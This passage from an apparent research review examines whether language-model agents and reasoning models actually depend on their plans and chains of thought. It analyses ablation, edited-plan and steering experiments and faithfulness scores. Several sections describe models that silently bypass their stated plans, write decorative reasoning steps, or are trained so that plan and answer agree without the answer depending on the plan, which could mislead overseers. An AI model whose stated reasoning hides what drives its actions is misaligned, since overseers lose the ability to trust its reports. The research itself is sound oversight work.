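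These results help distinguish the three causal models of an executor. Under the idle-plan and double-route models, a wrong preplan should not cause failures on problems the executor can solve unaided. Yet Qwen3-4B solved at least 237 problems with the placeholder that it failed with the wrong preplan. The fallback model fits better: the executor acts on the preplan if it has usable content, and otherwise does its own analysis. This inference assumes that the wrong preplan did not also interfere with the model's own route.

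### Following the wrong text or being confused by it

That assumption may be wrong, because an analysis of a triangle placed before an algebra problem might disrupt a model's reasoning even if the model doesn't use it as a plan. Wang and Zhang treat the placeholder as a placebo, which rules out one version of this objection. The placeholder and the triangle analysis are both foreign text in the same position, so replacing the preplan cannot by itself explain the collapse.

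The placebo has no content that could conflict with the problem, so it does not control for the effect of such a conflict. The experiment also did not test the trained model without a preplan, so the three-point loss may combine the effect of missing information with a reaction to an odd text. Before this training, Qwen3-4B scored 96.0% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which suggests that it did not need the preplan's information for most problems, but training may have changed how well it works without a preplan.

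Even with the wrong preplan, Qwen3-4B solved 79.2% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. It could therefore still solve many of the problems on which its most common answer was wrong. Both explanations fit this result, since the model might have followed the preplan on only some attempts or become confused on only some of them.

The methods in the failed solutions would be better evidence than the scores of whether the model followed the wrong preplan or was confused by it. A model that followed it should tend to use methods suited to the other problem, while a confused model should make more scattered errors. Another test would be to label the wrong preplan as notes on a different problem. Most of the harm should disappear if it came from following the preplan, but would probably remain if the text was just distracting. Following is the more likely explanation because the training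 rewarded plans that matched the preplan. For the same reason, the result may not apply to models without such training.

The smaller differences in the table are weaker evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 11 fewer problems with the placeholder, a difference that chance could explain. Wang and Zhang conclude that the models rely on the preplan's content and not on the order of its sentences. Their conclusion does not fit Llama 3.1 8B, which did worse with shuffled sentences than with the placeholder.

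### What observed adherence adds

If an agent never carries out a planned step, executing that step can't have produced the result. Adherence scores, unlike success rates, can therefore rule out some explanations of a success. On the web-browsing benchmark Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 passed Oota and colleagues' strict check in 39% of runs with four or five planned steps, but in only 6% of runs with more than ten.

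This decline may reflect how strict the checker is rather than a plan losing influence over time. An agent with a constant 80% chance of matching each step would pass 41% of the time with four steps and 9% with eleven, which is close to the observed pattern.

A high score would be just as ambiguous when the agent wrote the plan itself. To measure how much the plan adds, an experimenter could take runs made without a plan and score them against a plan the same model wrote for the same task. If those runs passed as often as runs made with a plan, the plan would not explain the agreement. Oota and colleagues already have the runs needed for this comparison, because they also ran agents with no declared plan.

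They did test what happens when software enforces the plan's structure. Success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. They attribute the gains to better execution of the plans, but the software also gave agents other advantages. One version revised the remaining steps after each observation. Another, which did best on ALFWorld, carried out several candidate plans and kept the attempt a judge preferred. Some of the improvement could therefore come from having more chances to succeed.

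Correlations between compliance and success don't establish the plan's effect either. Liu and colleagues found that successful runs were significantly more compliant for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 mini's failed runs were, if anything, slightly more compliant than its successful ones, probably because it followed the plan more closely on hard problems. Problem difficulty affects both compliance and success, so the correlation can be positive or negative regardless of the plan's effect.

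### The plan's effect given everything else

When an experiment removes or replaces a plan, the executor still has the task description, the tools, its habits from training and time to try again. The experiment measures the plan's effect given these other resources, so the same plan can have a large effect on one executor and almost none on another.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without a task list that the agent writes, updates and sees again on every turn. The list kept weaker models running long enough to attempt an edit, which raised both success and cost. It barely changed success for stronger models but reduced their cost, mainly by cutting redundant checks after the edit, so these models were clearly not ignoring their plans. Switching off the list also removed the planning instructions, the reminder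 to make a plan and the tool for updating it, so the comparison measures the combined effect of all four.

The plan's content also matters. In *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025), an agent attempts a task, writes a plan based on that attempt, and tries again with the plan in its context. This improved GPT-5's performance, at the high reasoning setting, by 7.2% relative to an established coding agent. Unlike SWE-agent's four standard phases, such a plan can contain facts about the particular task. But the agent also benefited from a first attempt, so the improvement can't be attributed to the plan alone.

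The estimate also depends on what replaces the plan. For Qwen3-4B, the effect of its own preplan is 3 points compared with a placeholder and 50 points compared with a preplan from another problem. Which comparison to use depends on the decision. An overseer deciding whether to stop supplying plans needs a comparison with no plan, while one worried about approving a bad plan needs a comparison with a bad one. A small loss after deleting the plan does not show that the executor will follow a plan that conflicts with its habits. Devstral-small did nearly as well without the standard plan, and when the plan put patching first, it still wrote the reproduction test before the patch.

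## Experiments in which the edited plan calls for a different answer

An edited plan can lead to a different answer from the one the task supports. Suppose the wrong invoice dates come from a fault in the billing configuration, and the experimenter changes the plan to name the invoice template instead. The plan and the executor's own search now lead to different files, so the file the executor edits shows which of the two it followed.

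When the plan is edited, the executor works with task information from one situation and a plan from another, as in a natural direct effect. An edited plan can imply one specific wrong answer out of many, whereas a mismatched preplan implies no particular answer. A model that the edit merely disrupts will rarely give that specific answer by chance.

The three causal models of an executor don't cover edited plans that call for a different answer, because they have no rule for which route takes priority when routes lead to different results. A conflict experiment measures which one does.

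### Edits that imply a known answer

Somov and colleagues chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into an answer, so they could determine exactly which answer an edited structure calls for. They tested 12 models, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. In each benchmark, the model writes a structure, which serves as the plan, and then an answer.

| Benchmark | Structure that the model writes | Rule for the answer |
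|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | True or False for each rubric item about a student's chemistry answer | Count the items marked True |
| AVeriTeC | True or False for each question about a factual claim | Supported or refuted, depending on the marks |
| TabFact | A query that checks a statement against a table | Run the query |
| CRUXEval | A line-by-line record of the variables in a short Python function | Finish the calculation from the recorded values |

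The researchers then edit the structure, insert it as if the model had written it, and ask the model for only the answer, with the original task still in context. If the model's structure was correct, they make a *counterfactual* edit, which introduces an error and changes the answer the structure implies. If the structure was wrong, they make a *correction*, which replaces it with the right one.

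In one example, a student explains why removing each additional electron from a silicon atom takes more energy. Qwen-3 8B correctly marks seven of the eight rubric items True and gives a grade of 7. The researchers then change the item on how potential energy relates to ionization energy from True to False. The student's answer still deserves a 7, but the model gives a 6, in line with the edited rubric.

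To define the scores, let m be the model's own structure and m\* the edited one, and let y and y\* be the answers that the model gives with each. C(m) is the answer that the rule derives from m. The study reports three rates:

- **F_ID**, or self-consistency, is the share of cases in which y = C(m).
- **F_OOD**, or consistency after the edit, is the share in which y\* = C(m\*).
- **F_Strong** is the share in which both equations hold.

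The grading example counts towards all three scores. Somov and colleagues take the gap between F_ID and F_Strong as the sign of a model that looks faithful but disregards edits, but random errors also produce a gap. A model that relies entirely on the rubric but miscounts 15% of the time, independently each time, has an F_ID of 0.85 and an F_Strong of about 0.72. Comparing F_ID with F_OOD avoids this problem.

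F_OOD has two weaknesses. AVeriTeC and TabFact have only two possible answers, so a model that changes its answer out of confusion will often seem to have followed the edit. Corrections also create no conflict when the model can get the right answer directly from the task, because the corrected structure leads to the same answer. Qwen3-235B, the largest model, matched the edited TabFact queries in 77% of cases and its own queries in only 66%, and corrections of this kind may partly explain the gap.

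*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), a benchmark that inserts flawed reasoning into a model's output, counts only the cases in which the inserted reasoning opposes the model's own conclusion. Han, Lee and Do argue that an unchanged answer is ambiguous when the two agree. The two were opposed in 73% of cases on average, so a study that doesn't exclude the rest could include many trials that don't test whether the model follows the inserted reasoning.

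### Models that can do the task alone

The table gives the scores that bear most directly on unaided ability.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy without the structure | F_ID | F_OOD | F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Qwen-3 32B | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| RiceChem | Llama-3.1 70B | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| RiceChem | Qwen3-235B | not measured | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| AVeriTeC | mean of 11 models | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
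| CRUXEval | Qwen3-235B | not measured | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The AVeriTeC mean excludes Qwen3-235B, whose accuracy on that benchmark was 0.40 with the standard prompt and zero with a more forceful one. Since each question has two possible answers, an accuracy of zero suggests unusable output more than bad judgment.

On RiceChem, where the models averaged 0.27 without a rubric, the three largest lost only 6 to 13 points between F_ID and F_Strong. These losses overstate the effect of the edits, because all three models matched the edited rubric at least as often as their own. Occasional miscounting would produce losses of about this size.

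The rubrics did not make the grades more accurate. The eleven models that were also tested without a rubric averaged 0.27 in both conditions. The grades of the larger models still depended heavily on the rubric, so measuring only accuracy gains would have missed its effect.

On AVeriTeC, by contrast, the models did well without a checklist, and their verdicts often stayed the same when the researchers edited one. But writing the checklist lowered the average accuracy of these eleven models from 0.82 to 0.61, so something about the checklist or its format was influencing verdicts even without an edit. A model whose verdict stays the same after an edit has therefore not necessarily been ignoring its checklist.

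CRUXEval has no unaided score, but its results still differ sharply between stronger and weaker models. In one example, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 should return 8. The researchers change the recorded intermediate value from 4 to 7, which implies an answer of 14. Qwen3-235B answered 71% of the CRUXEval questions correctly when it wrote its own record. Its answers were consistent with its own records in 74% of cases and with the edited records in 16%. The four smallest models answered 20 to 31% correctly, and each was about as consistent with edited records as with its own. A model that can't work out what the code returns without a record has little basis for rejecting a wrong one.

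A model that can answer correctly without a checklist may still follow an edited one. On AVeriTeC, Falcon-3 7B was 93% accurate without a checklist, and its consistency fell only from 0.87 to 0.83 after the edits. Qwen-3 8B was 83% accurate without one, and its consistency fell from 0.72 to 0.41. Both models could usually reach the right answer on their own, but only Qwen-3 8B regularly favored its own answer over the edited checklist's. Accuracy without a plan shows only that a model could override its plan, so researchers have to test separately whether it does.

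The direction of the edit also mattered. On RiceChem in particular, models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections, even though corrections agree with the evidence. This is probably because researchers can correct a rubric only where the model has misread the student's answer, and a model that misread it once may misread it again when it grades directly. An overseer who corrects a mistaken plan faces the same problem, because the executor may still act on the misunderstanding that produced the plan.

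### Miscalculation or bypass

A model might fail to follow an edited structure because it cannot work out what the structure implies, or because it bypasses the structure and answers from the task. To separate these causes, Somov and colleagues gave the models a tool that applies the rule. The model copied its rubric marks, query or record into a tool call, and the tool's output became the answer. Most gaps between F_ID and F_Strong shrank below 0.03. The exceptions were mainly small models on RiceChem. Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 0.26, and Falcon-3 3B had a gap of 0.18, almost the same as without the tool.

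Somov and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty in computing the answer. The smaller models certainly had such difficulty. In a second published grading example, Qwen-3 8B marks four items True but misjudges its own rubric and gives a grade of 6. Somov and colleagues describe this rubric as supporting a 6, but by their own rule it supports a 4. When they supply the corrected rubric, with two items marked True, the model correctly gives a 2.

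The tool experiment cannot establish their conclusion in general, because the tool both does the calculation and removes the model's chance to answer directly. A model that had always bypassed its structure would show the same improvement, provided it copied accurately.

Other results in the study point to bypass in the larger models. Doubling 7 is no harder than doubling 4, so difficulty of calculation does not explain why Qwen3-235B matched so few edited CRUXEval records. Accuracy provides another test. If the models had been deriving their answers from their structures and making slips, an exact tool should have made them more accurate. Average accuracy instead fell on three of the four benchmarks:

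| Benchmark | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| TabFact | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| CRUXEval | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Malformed tool calls and queries that do not run could account for part of the decline, especially in small models. But scores also fell for larger models, from 0.71 to 0.58 for Qwen3-235B on CRUXEval and from 0.73 to 0.60 for Qwen-3 32B on TabFact. The simplest explanation is that, even in unedited runs, these models often answered correctly when their written structures were wrong, because they also used the code or the table.

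A third possible cause of some failures on AVeriTeC is that the model misunderstands how the checklist marks determine the verdict. The fixed instructions tell the model to base its verdict on the checklist but do not spell out this rule, so the model has to infer it from worked examples in the prompt.

### An answer that must pass through the structure

Low gaps with the tool are also weak evidence that a model uses its structure when it can answer directly. Once the tool's output counts as the answer, the model can affect the result only through what it copies into the call, so the experiment shows only that the structure is sufficient. Similarly, when an executor copies an approved file name into an editing script, that does not show it would have chosen the file by itself.

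The result does rule out one strong form of bypass, in which a model alters the marks as it copies them so that the tool returns the model's own answer. Misreporting the edited structure in this way was the only way for the models to keep their own answers. They seldom did it, even though many of them had disregarded the structure when asked for a verdict directly.

For an overseer, ensuring that the work follows the plan may matter more than knowing whether the executor would follow it on its own. If software carries out the approved steps, the plan determines what is done, whatever the model would have done. The figures suggest that this can reduce accuracy, since the executor can no longer make up for a bad plan. The plan must also be precise enough for software to carry out. "Correct the time-zone setting" is not precise enough, because someone still has to decide what the correct setting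 is.

### Telling or training the model to follow the structure

Somov and colleagues also tried stronger instructions. In one version of the prompt, they warned the model that someone might have altered the structure and told it to put the structure before the task if the two conflicted. In the strongest version, they called the structure the ultimate truth and said that only compliance with it counted.

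The strongest prompts raised average F_Strong only slightly over the standard ones, from 0.46 to 0.48 on RiceChem across all 12 models and from 0.49 to 0.56 on AVeriTeC with Qwen3-235B left out. Somov and colleagues conclude that instructions do not materially close the gap. That is fair for the smaller models, but some of the larger ones improved substantially on AVeriTeC. Qwen-3 32B's consistency with edited checklists rose from 0.60 to 0.84, matching its consistency with its own checklists, and Llama-3.1 70B's rose from 0.74 to 0.85. The stronger wording did not make the rule easier to apply, so these models must already have been able to follow the edited checklist but had been giving it lower priority.

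The instruction had no such effect on Qwen3-235B on CRUXEval, where consistency after edits stayed at about 0.16. A model may defer on facts but not on arithmetic because an edited record of a program can be checked against the code above it, while the answer to a factual question is open to dispute. The results come from different models, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

The researchers also trained two models by direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. Qwen-3 8B's F_Strong rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on RiceChem and from 0.30 to 0.37 on CRUXEval. On AVeriTeC it fell from 0.31 to 0.29, even though the trained model's verdicts matched its checklists 93% of the time. Llama-3.1 8B improved by only two or three points on RiceChem and AVeriTeC. So training can produce a model whose plan and answer nearly always agree without making the answer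 depend on the plan. An overseer who checked only for agreement would be most misled on AVeriTeC.

### How settled the executor already is

The strength of a model's own route to an answer varies within a run as well as between tasks. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured it in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* as gpt-oss-20b moved through a small text maze, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at various points, forced it to choose immediately among the four possible moves, and recorded the probability of the move it made in the uninterrupted run. They call this probability its confidence.

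At 240 such points they added a sentence in the model's voice, saying that it should double-check and that the correct move was the one it had ranked second most likely. The table covers the 201 cases in which that move differed from the one the model eventually made.

| Confidence in the eventual move | Cases in which the model adopted the inserted move |
|---|---|
| below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
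| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases, so extra text alone does not explain the effect. Confidence tends to rise as reasoning goes on, but the link between confidence and resistance weakened without disappearing after controlling for position in the text.

Even when nearly certain of its answer, the model usually switched to the inserted move, unlike Qwen3-235B with edited program records. The inserted sentence names the move, while an edited record only implies an answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that models tend to repeat an answer the text states explicitly. Removing only the final answer statement from worked mathematics solutions made Qwen 2.5-3B about 19 times less sensitive to corruption at the end of the text. This suggests that some of the 62.5% could be copying.

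Copying a stated answer probably doesn't fully explain the effect. In a second experiment, Okcu and colleagues paired the maze position from one decision with the opening of the reasoning from another, which had ended in a different move. Whether they transplanted the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning, the model gave the move from that reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that went with the actual position. The model typically first mentions a candidate move about 30% of the way through its reasoning, so the shortest transplants would often have contained no move to copy. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases.

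Both experiments forced a move straight after the inserted text, and the model might have chosen a different move if it had been able to continue first. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) changed a digit in a model's written addition of two three-digit numbers and let the same model continue. Of 60 sampled continuations, only two carried the error through to a wrong total, while 44 explicitly corrected it. The other 14 reached the right total anyway, either through an odd extra step or by disregarding the written working.

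An executor reads its approved plan before it has settled on an approach, which is when the maze results suggest that text has the most influence. But it then has many steps in which to notice a conflict and return to its own judgment. A test that measures only the next action will probably overstate how far into a long repair an agent will follow a wrong plan.

### Open and silent departures

When an executor overrides a plan, the overseer needs to know whether the output acknowledges this. Han and colleagues use a score that distinguishes acknowledged overrides from silent ones. They put a flawed argument at the start of the reasoning of twelve open models and let each model continue, over 7,186 problems in seven subjects. A model that departs from the argument still counts as consistent if it identifies the flaw, but not if it returns to the right answer without comment. To count as faithful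 overall, an output must be consistent with and without the inserted argument, and the argument must have changed the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer.

By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful, mostly because the models became inconsistent after the insertion and less often because the insertion had no effect. The average pass rate was 24% on code and 28% on mathematics, compared with 70% on legal decisions. Han and colleagues suggest that when a problem has a single right answer, the model has to repair the error somewhere, which makes silent repairs more likely. Software repair resembles code and mathematics in this respect.

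Because the definition requires the conclusion to change, a model that points out the flaw in the inserted argument and returns to its original answer counts as consistent but unfaithful, even though its objection shows that it took the argument into account. The same problem arises with plans. If an executor outputs "the plan names the template, but the fault is in the configuration" and then edits the configuration, the experiment measures no effect on the repair, although the executor did not ignore the plan. Experimenters should therefore record objections as well as answers.

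Most of these studies also present the edited text as the model's own words. When Han and colleagues inserted reasoning through the conversation with closed commercial models, the models often treated it as input from the user. A supplied plan does come from someone else, and an executor might defer to it more than to its own notes, or check it more carefully. Experiments that edit structures the model wrote itself don't show which of these it would do.

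### Conflict and agreement

A conflict experiment shows which route determines the answer when the two routes lead to different answers. The overseer usually wants to know which route produced the answer in the original run, where both led to the same one, and neither possible result of the experiment settles that.

If the executor follows the edited plan to the wrong file, it gives the plan priority when the plan conflicts with its own search. But in the original run, that search may have found the right file at the same time, which would make the repair overdetermined. If the executor rejects the edited plan, it may still have followed the original plan throughout because it detected no errors in it.

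Kang and colleagues found direct evidence that an edit can change how the model reaches its answer. Across five steps of the written additions, the model's next number matched the edited digit 39.3% of the time on average. At one of these steps, the model followed the edit in 21.1% of cases. They then replaced its attention pattern, which determines how much it draws on each earlier part of the text, with patterns from unedited runs, and the rate rose to 73.3%. Patterns from other edited runs gave 14.7%, so the replacement alone does not explain the increase. The model seems to have detected the inconsistency and drawn less on the altered step, so editing alone underestimated how much that step could contribute when the text had no inconsistency.

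The 73.3% figure comes from a model working under an imposed pattern, so it doesn't measure ordinary reliance either. It also covers only one step of a simple task in one model. But the mechanism would be a problem for any edit that an executor can recognise as a mistake, and stronger executors will recognise more mistakes.

One remedy is to make the edited plan call for something different but equally acceptable. Li and colleagues did this when they reversed the order of two customer-service lookups. Such an edit doesn't make the plan look wrong, so the executor is more likely to behave as it would in an ordinary run. However, the result applies only to choices that the task leaves open. An executor that follows the plan on which record to open first may still depart from it on where the fault lies.

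## Experiments that weaken the model's other route to the answer

In a conflict experiment, the plan and the executor's own route lead to different results. An experimenter can also leave the plan unchanged and make that route fail, either by damaging it or by choosing tasks it can't solve. If deleting the plan then changes the result, the plan can produce the original result, and the second route explains why deleting the plan has no effect on ordinary tasks.

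Most of this research examines single steps of chain-of-thought reasoning, not whole plans. For a single step, the model's other route to the answer is mainly the surrounding steps, which often contain the same information.

### Joint steps and alternative steps

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which a step can contribute to an answer. In its example, the problem is to find the distance between the circumcentre and the incentre of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15. In the "and" case, one step computes the two radii, R = 65/8 and r = 4, and the next puts them into Euler's formula, distance² = R(R − 2r). The answer, √65/8, needs both steps. In the "or" case, one step applies Euler's formula and another checks the result by working out the coordinates of the two centres. Either step is enough, so altering just one leaves the answer unchanged,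 and a deletion test would wrongly label both as unused.

Zhao and colleagues therefore test each step twice. Let s be the step, C the reasoning before it, s′ and C′ their altered versions, and y\* the model's answer after its complete reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after the step, add the words "The final result is" and measure the probability that the model gives to y\*.

- **Intact context (necessity):** P(y\* | C, s) − P(y\* | C, s′)
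- **Corrupted context (sufficiency):** P(y\* | C′, s) − P(y\* | C′, s′)

The True-Thinking Score is the average of the absolute values of these two differences, so it runs from 0 to 1. Because the values are absolute, a mistaken step can also score highly if it pushes the model away from y\*.

In an invented example, one step repeats an earlier calculation as a check. With the earlier steps intact, the model gives y\* a probability of 0.95 after the original check and 0.94 after an altered one, a difference of 0.01. With the earlier steps corrupted, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.10, a difference of 0.70. The step's score is the average of the two differences, (0.01 + 0.70)/2 = 0.355, whereas the first test alone would have given it 0.01.

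Averaging the two differences hides which context a step matters in, because a step that matters in only one can score at most 0.5 either way. The same would happen with plans if the executor's information took the place of the context. The two differences would then be TE − NDE and the NIE from mediation analysis. A plan would score 0 if the executor bypasses it, 1 if it provides the only route to the answer, and 0.5 if either route is enough or if the executor needs both. Reporting the two differences separately would distinguish the last two cases.

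### Scores on competition problems

Zhao and colleagues scored the reasoning of three small open models on several sets of problems. On the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the mean score for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. High and low scores alternated within the same chain of reasoning. About 12% of the steps in which this model appeared to check its work scored close to zero. Zhao and colleagues call low-scoring steps "decorative".

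The 2.3% figure understates how many steps mattered. A step can score above 0.7 only if both differences exceed 0.4, which excludes every step that works purely as an "and" or an "or" step, even though the score was designed to detect both kinds. The invented check above would not qualify either. The 6.4% figure is fairer, but even by that count most steps had little measured effect.

Some scores may also be low because the corruption failed to weaken the other route. In the mathematics experiments, the researchers corrupted the context by adding small random offsets, between −3 and 3, to its numbers, which left reasoning without numbers intact. For a set of commonsense questions, they had another model write subtle distortions instead. The original question also remained available, so a model that could answer from it alone would show no difference in either test.

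*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) removed the question, leaving the corrupted reasoning as the only context. Models, especially the larger ones, still sometimes gave correct final answers. They may have repaired the errors, or recovered the question from the reasoning, which often restates it.

### Steering a model towards or away from a step

The score would be more convincing if it tracked something inside the model that controls whether a step affects the answer. To test this, Zhao and colleagues recorded the model's internal activations at steps that scored at least 0.9 and at steps that scored zero. They averaged each group and took the difference, which gave them a direction they could add to or subtract from the activations at a new step.

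The *engagement test* used cases where the model had answered correctly despite an altered step. The researchers added the direction at that step and counted how often the answer became wrong, as it should if the model started to use the altered step. The *disengagement test* used cases where an altered step had led the model to a wrong answer. The researchers subtracted the direction and counted how often the right answer returned. The table gives the results on AIME problems for a direction extracted from a different competition.

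| Model | Engagement, random direction | Engagement, score-based direction | Disengagement, random direction | Disengagement, score-based direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.5% | 55.5% | 21.4% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2.5% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 47.1% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 6.5% | 39.0% | 76.5% | 91.2% |

The score-based direction clearly had a larger effect than a random one of the same size, so the score is not just noise. However, the engagement test counts any wrong answer as a success, even if it isn't the answer that the altered step implies, so the direction might simply disrupt the calculation. Disruption is a less likely explanation when a right answer returns, but a random direction restored Nemotron's right answers in three quarters of cases. The figures also come from whichever layer gave the highest rate, which inflates the results for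 every method.

Results on another set of mathematics problems also support using two contexts. A direction based only on the intact-context difference changed 10.0% of answers in one test and 41.6% in the other. Using the full score raised these rates to 38.0% and 62.5%.

It is less clear that the direction represents "thinking". A step scores 0.9 only if both differences are at least 0.8. A sentence that announces the final answer could easily reach that score, because the model has to answer immediately afterwards and can copy from the sentence. The direction may therefore partly capture a tendency to copy a nearby number.

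### Usable steps that the model did not use

Corrupting the context changes the process under study. In the invented example, the model may have taken its answer from the earlier steps and used the check only once those steps became unreliable. The 0.70 would then measure how well the check can replace those steps, rather than its effect in the original run.

An idle plan, which the executor would use only if its own search failed, produces the same two differences, 0 and 1, as a plan in the double-route and fallback models. The score is therefore 0.5 in all three cases. "True thinking" is too strong a name for a score that comes entirely from the corrupted context. Such a score does show that the step is sufficient, so the model can use it.

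### Unusual text

Random offsets also produce text that the model would hardly ever write. A correct sum such as 12 + 7 = 19 might become 14 + 6 = 22. The inconsistent numbers may lead the model to work from the question instead, which would make the step look unimportant. Or the model may rely on the only passage that still makes sense, which would make the step look more important than usual. Zhao and colleagues partly control for this by comparing the original and altered step within the same corrupted context, but both measurements still come from corrupted text.

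Changes that don't alter the reasoning's content can also have large effects. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that inserting random characters or irrelevant text often made the remaining reasoning more than 50% longer. Paraphrasing the reasoning shortened it by about 60% in most models.

One remedy is to let the model write the replacement. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resampled the reasoning from a chosen sentence onwards and kept the versions with the desired property. In decision-making tasks, artificial edits had smaller and less stable effects than this resampling. The researchers also resampled repeatedly until a sentence's content stopped reappearing later in the text, then measured the effect of its absence. This removes later duplicates without damaging anything. It would also suit agents that restate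 their plans, though it could take many runs to get one in which the plan never reappears.

### Forced answers

The True-Thinking Score relies on answers that the model gives before it has finished reasoning. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) stopped Qwen3-32B after the first 10% of its reasoning on 500 math problems. At least six of eight free continuations from that point were correct on 70% of the problems, but an immediate forced answer was correct on only 34%. For example, when asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, the model answered 50 when forced but reached the correct −50 in all eight free continuations.

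Wang and Zhu conclude that the model already "knows" the answer but cannot yet say it. However, the model may have finished the reasoning during the free continuations, so they don't show that the answer was settled at the cut. On either interpretation, a forced answer is a poor guide to the answer the model would have given after it finished reasoning.

Forced answers also depend on the wording of the request, especially early in the reasoning. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, followed the same unfinished reasoning with two differently worded requests for an answer. The answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the final third. One of their two models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which Zhao and colleagues also tested.

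The main consequence for the score is a bias against early steps. Suppose an early step sets up an equation that the whole solution depends on. If the model has to answer right after that step, the probability of y\* might be 0.02 with the correct equation and 0.01 with a wrong one. The step scores almost zero in both contexts, even though a wrong equation would ruin the finished solution. This probably helps explain why Zhao and colleagues found higher scores later in the reasoning.

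Forcing answers made sense because a model that can continue may repair the altered step, and its unchanged answer would then hide that it had read the step closely. But an executor normally continues after reading its plan, so a test of the plan's effect on the finished work has to let it finish.

### Pruning reasoning by necessity and sufficiency

In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency to shorten reasoning without losing accuracy. They also proposed using the framework to add missing steps, but their published algorithm only removes steps from chains that already reach the right answer.

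For each step in turn, the algorithm substitutes an alternative and has a model regenerate everything after it, avoiding the content of the original. A second model judges whether the new chain is valid. If the original chain always gives the right answer, the probability that the step is both necessary and sufficient reduces to

1 − P(right answer | the step is replaced and the rest regenerated).

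If nine of ten regenerated chains are valid, the estimate is 0.1. The algorithm drops the step if the estimate is below a chosen threshold.

On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, this pruning cut the chains of Qwen-2.5-72B from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. On AIME problems, it cut the chains only from 12.5 steps to 12.3, yet accuracy rose from 16.7% to 23.3%. Pruning can hardly explain that gain. The gain equals two problems in thirty, so it could be due to chance, and the algorithm also takes the correct answers as input, which may have raised accuracy.

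Training other models on the pruned chains is a better test of the chains' value. It raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 76.4% to 78.2% and shortened its answers by 37%. Training on the unpruned chains raised its accuracy to 81.6% but did not shorten its answers. The two other models in the study scored higher on this benchmark after training on the pruned chains than after training on the unpruned ones.

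Accuracy after pruning shows that the remaining steps and the question are enough to reach the right answer, but not that the model ignored the steps the algorithm removed. In the original run, the model may have used a step that it could easily have replaced, just as an executor may follow a plan for a repair that it could have managed alone. Zhao and colleagues similarly point out that the necessity test leaves the earlier steps intact and so misses the "or" case.

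In one version, the regenerated chains come from a different model than the one that wrote the original. A step then counts as unnecessary if the second model can reach the answer without it. This may be exactly what someone needs to shorten a text, but it is very weak evidence about how the first model reached its answer.

### Tasks that the model cannot do unaided

An experimenter can also look for tasks where the model has no other route to the answer, instead of damaging that route. Bürger and colleagues count reasoning as necessary for an answer if the model gives that answer less than 1% of the time when it has to respond immediately. If the model gives the answer half the time with reasoning, the lower bound on the probability of necessity implies that reasoning was necessary for at least 98% of those responses.

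To meet this criterion, a task must be hard enough that the model needs to reason and have enough possible answers that guessing rarely succeeds. Yes-or-no questions seldom qualify. Bürger and colleagues used medical cases with up to 48 possible diagnoses.

For plans, the right baseline is an executor that has no plan but can still reason, search and run tests. Forcing it to answer immediately would remove most of its own route to the answer and make the plan look more necessary than it is. Bürger and colleagues could read the unaided success rate from the probability of a single answer, but an executor's success depends on a long series of actions, so the experimenter has to estimate the rate from repeated runs. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence would take 299 consecutive failures. Three are too few, since an executor with a 20% chance of success would fail three times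 in a row about half the time.

The model's failures must also come from an inability to do the task. In Basu and Chakraborty's study, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 answered only 2% of GSM8K problems correctly without reasoning and 96% with it, so its reasoning looks necessary. But it also scored 3% on classifying reviews as positive or negative, where guessing would get about half right. Basu and Chakraborty tried three ways of asking for a direct answer and concluded that format did not cause the low scores. But a score so far below chance suggests that the model's output was unusable, rather than that it couldn't judge the reviews.

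Even well-chosen tasks have the same limitation as corrupting the context. An executor that keeps its plan as a backup will depend on it for all of these tasks, so they can't show whether it also depends on the plan for routine repairs.

### Necessary reasoning with unnecessary parts

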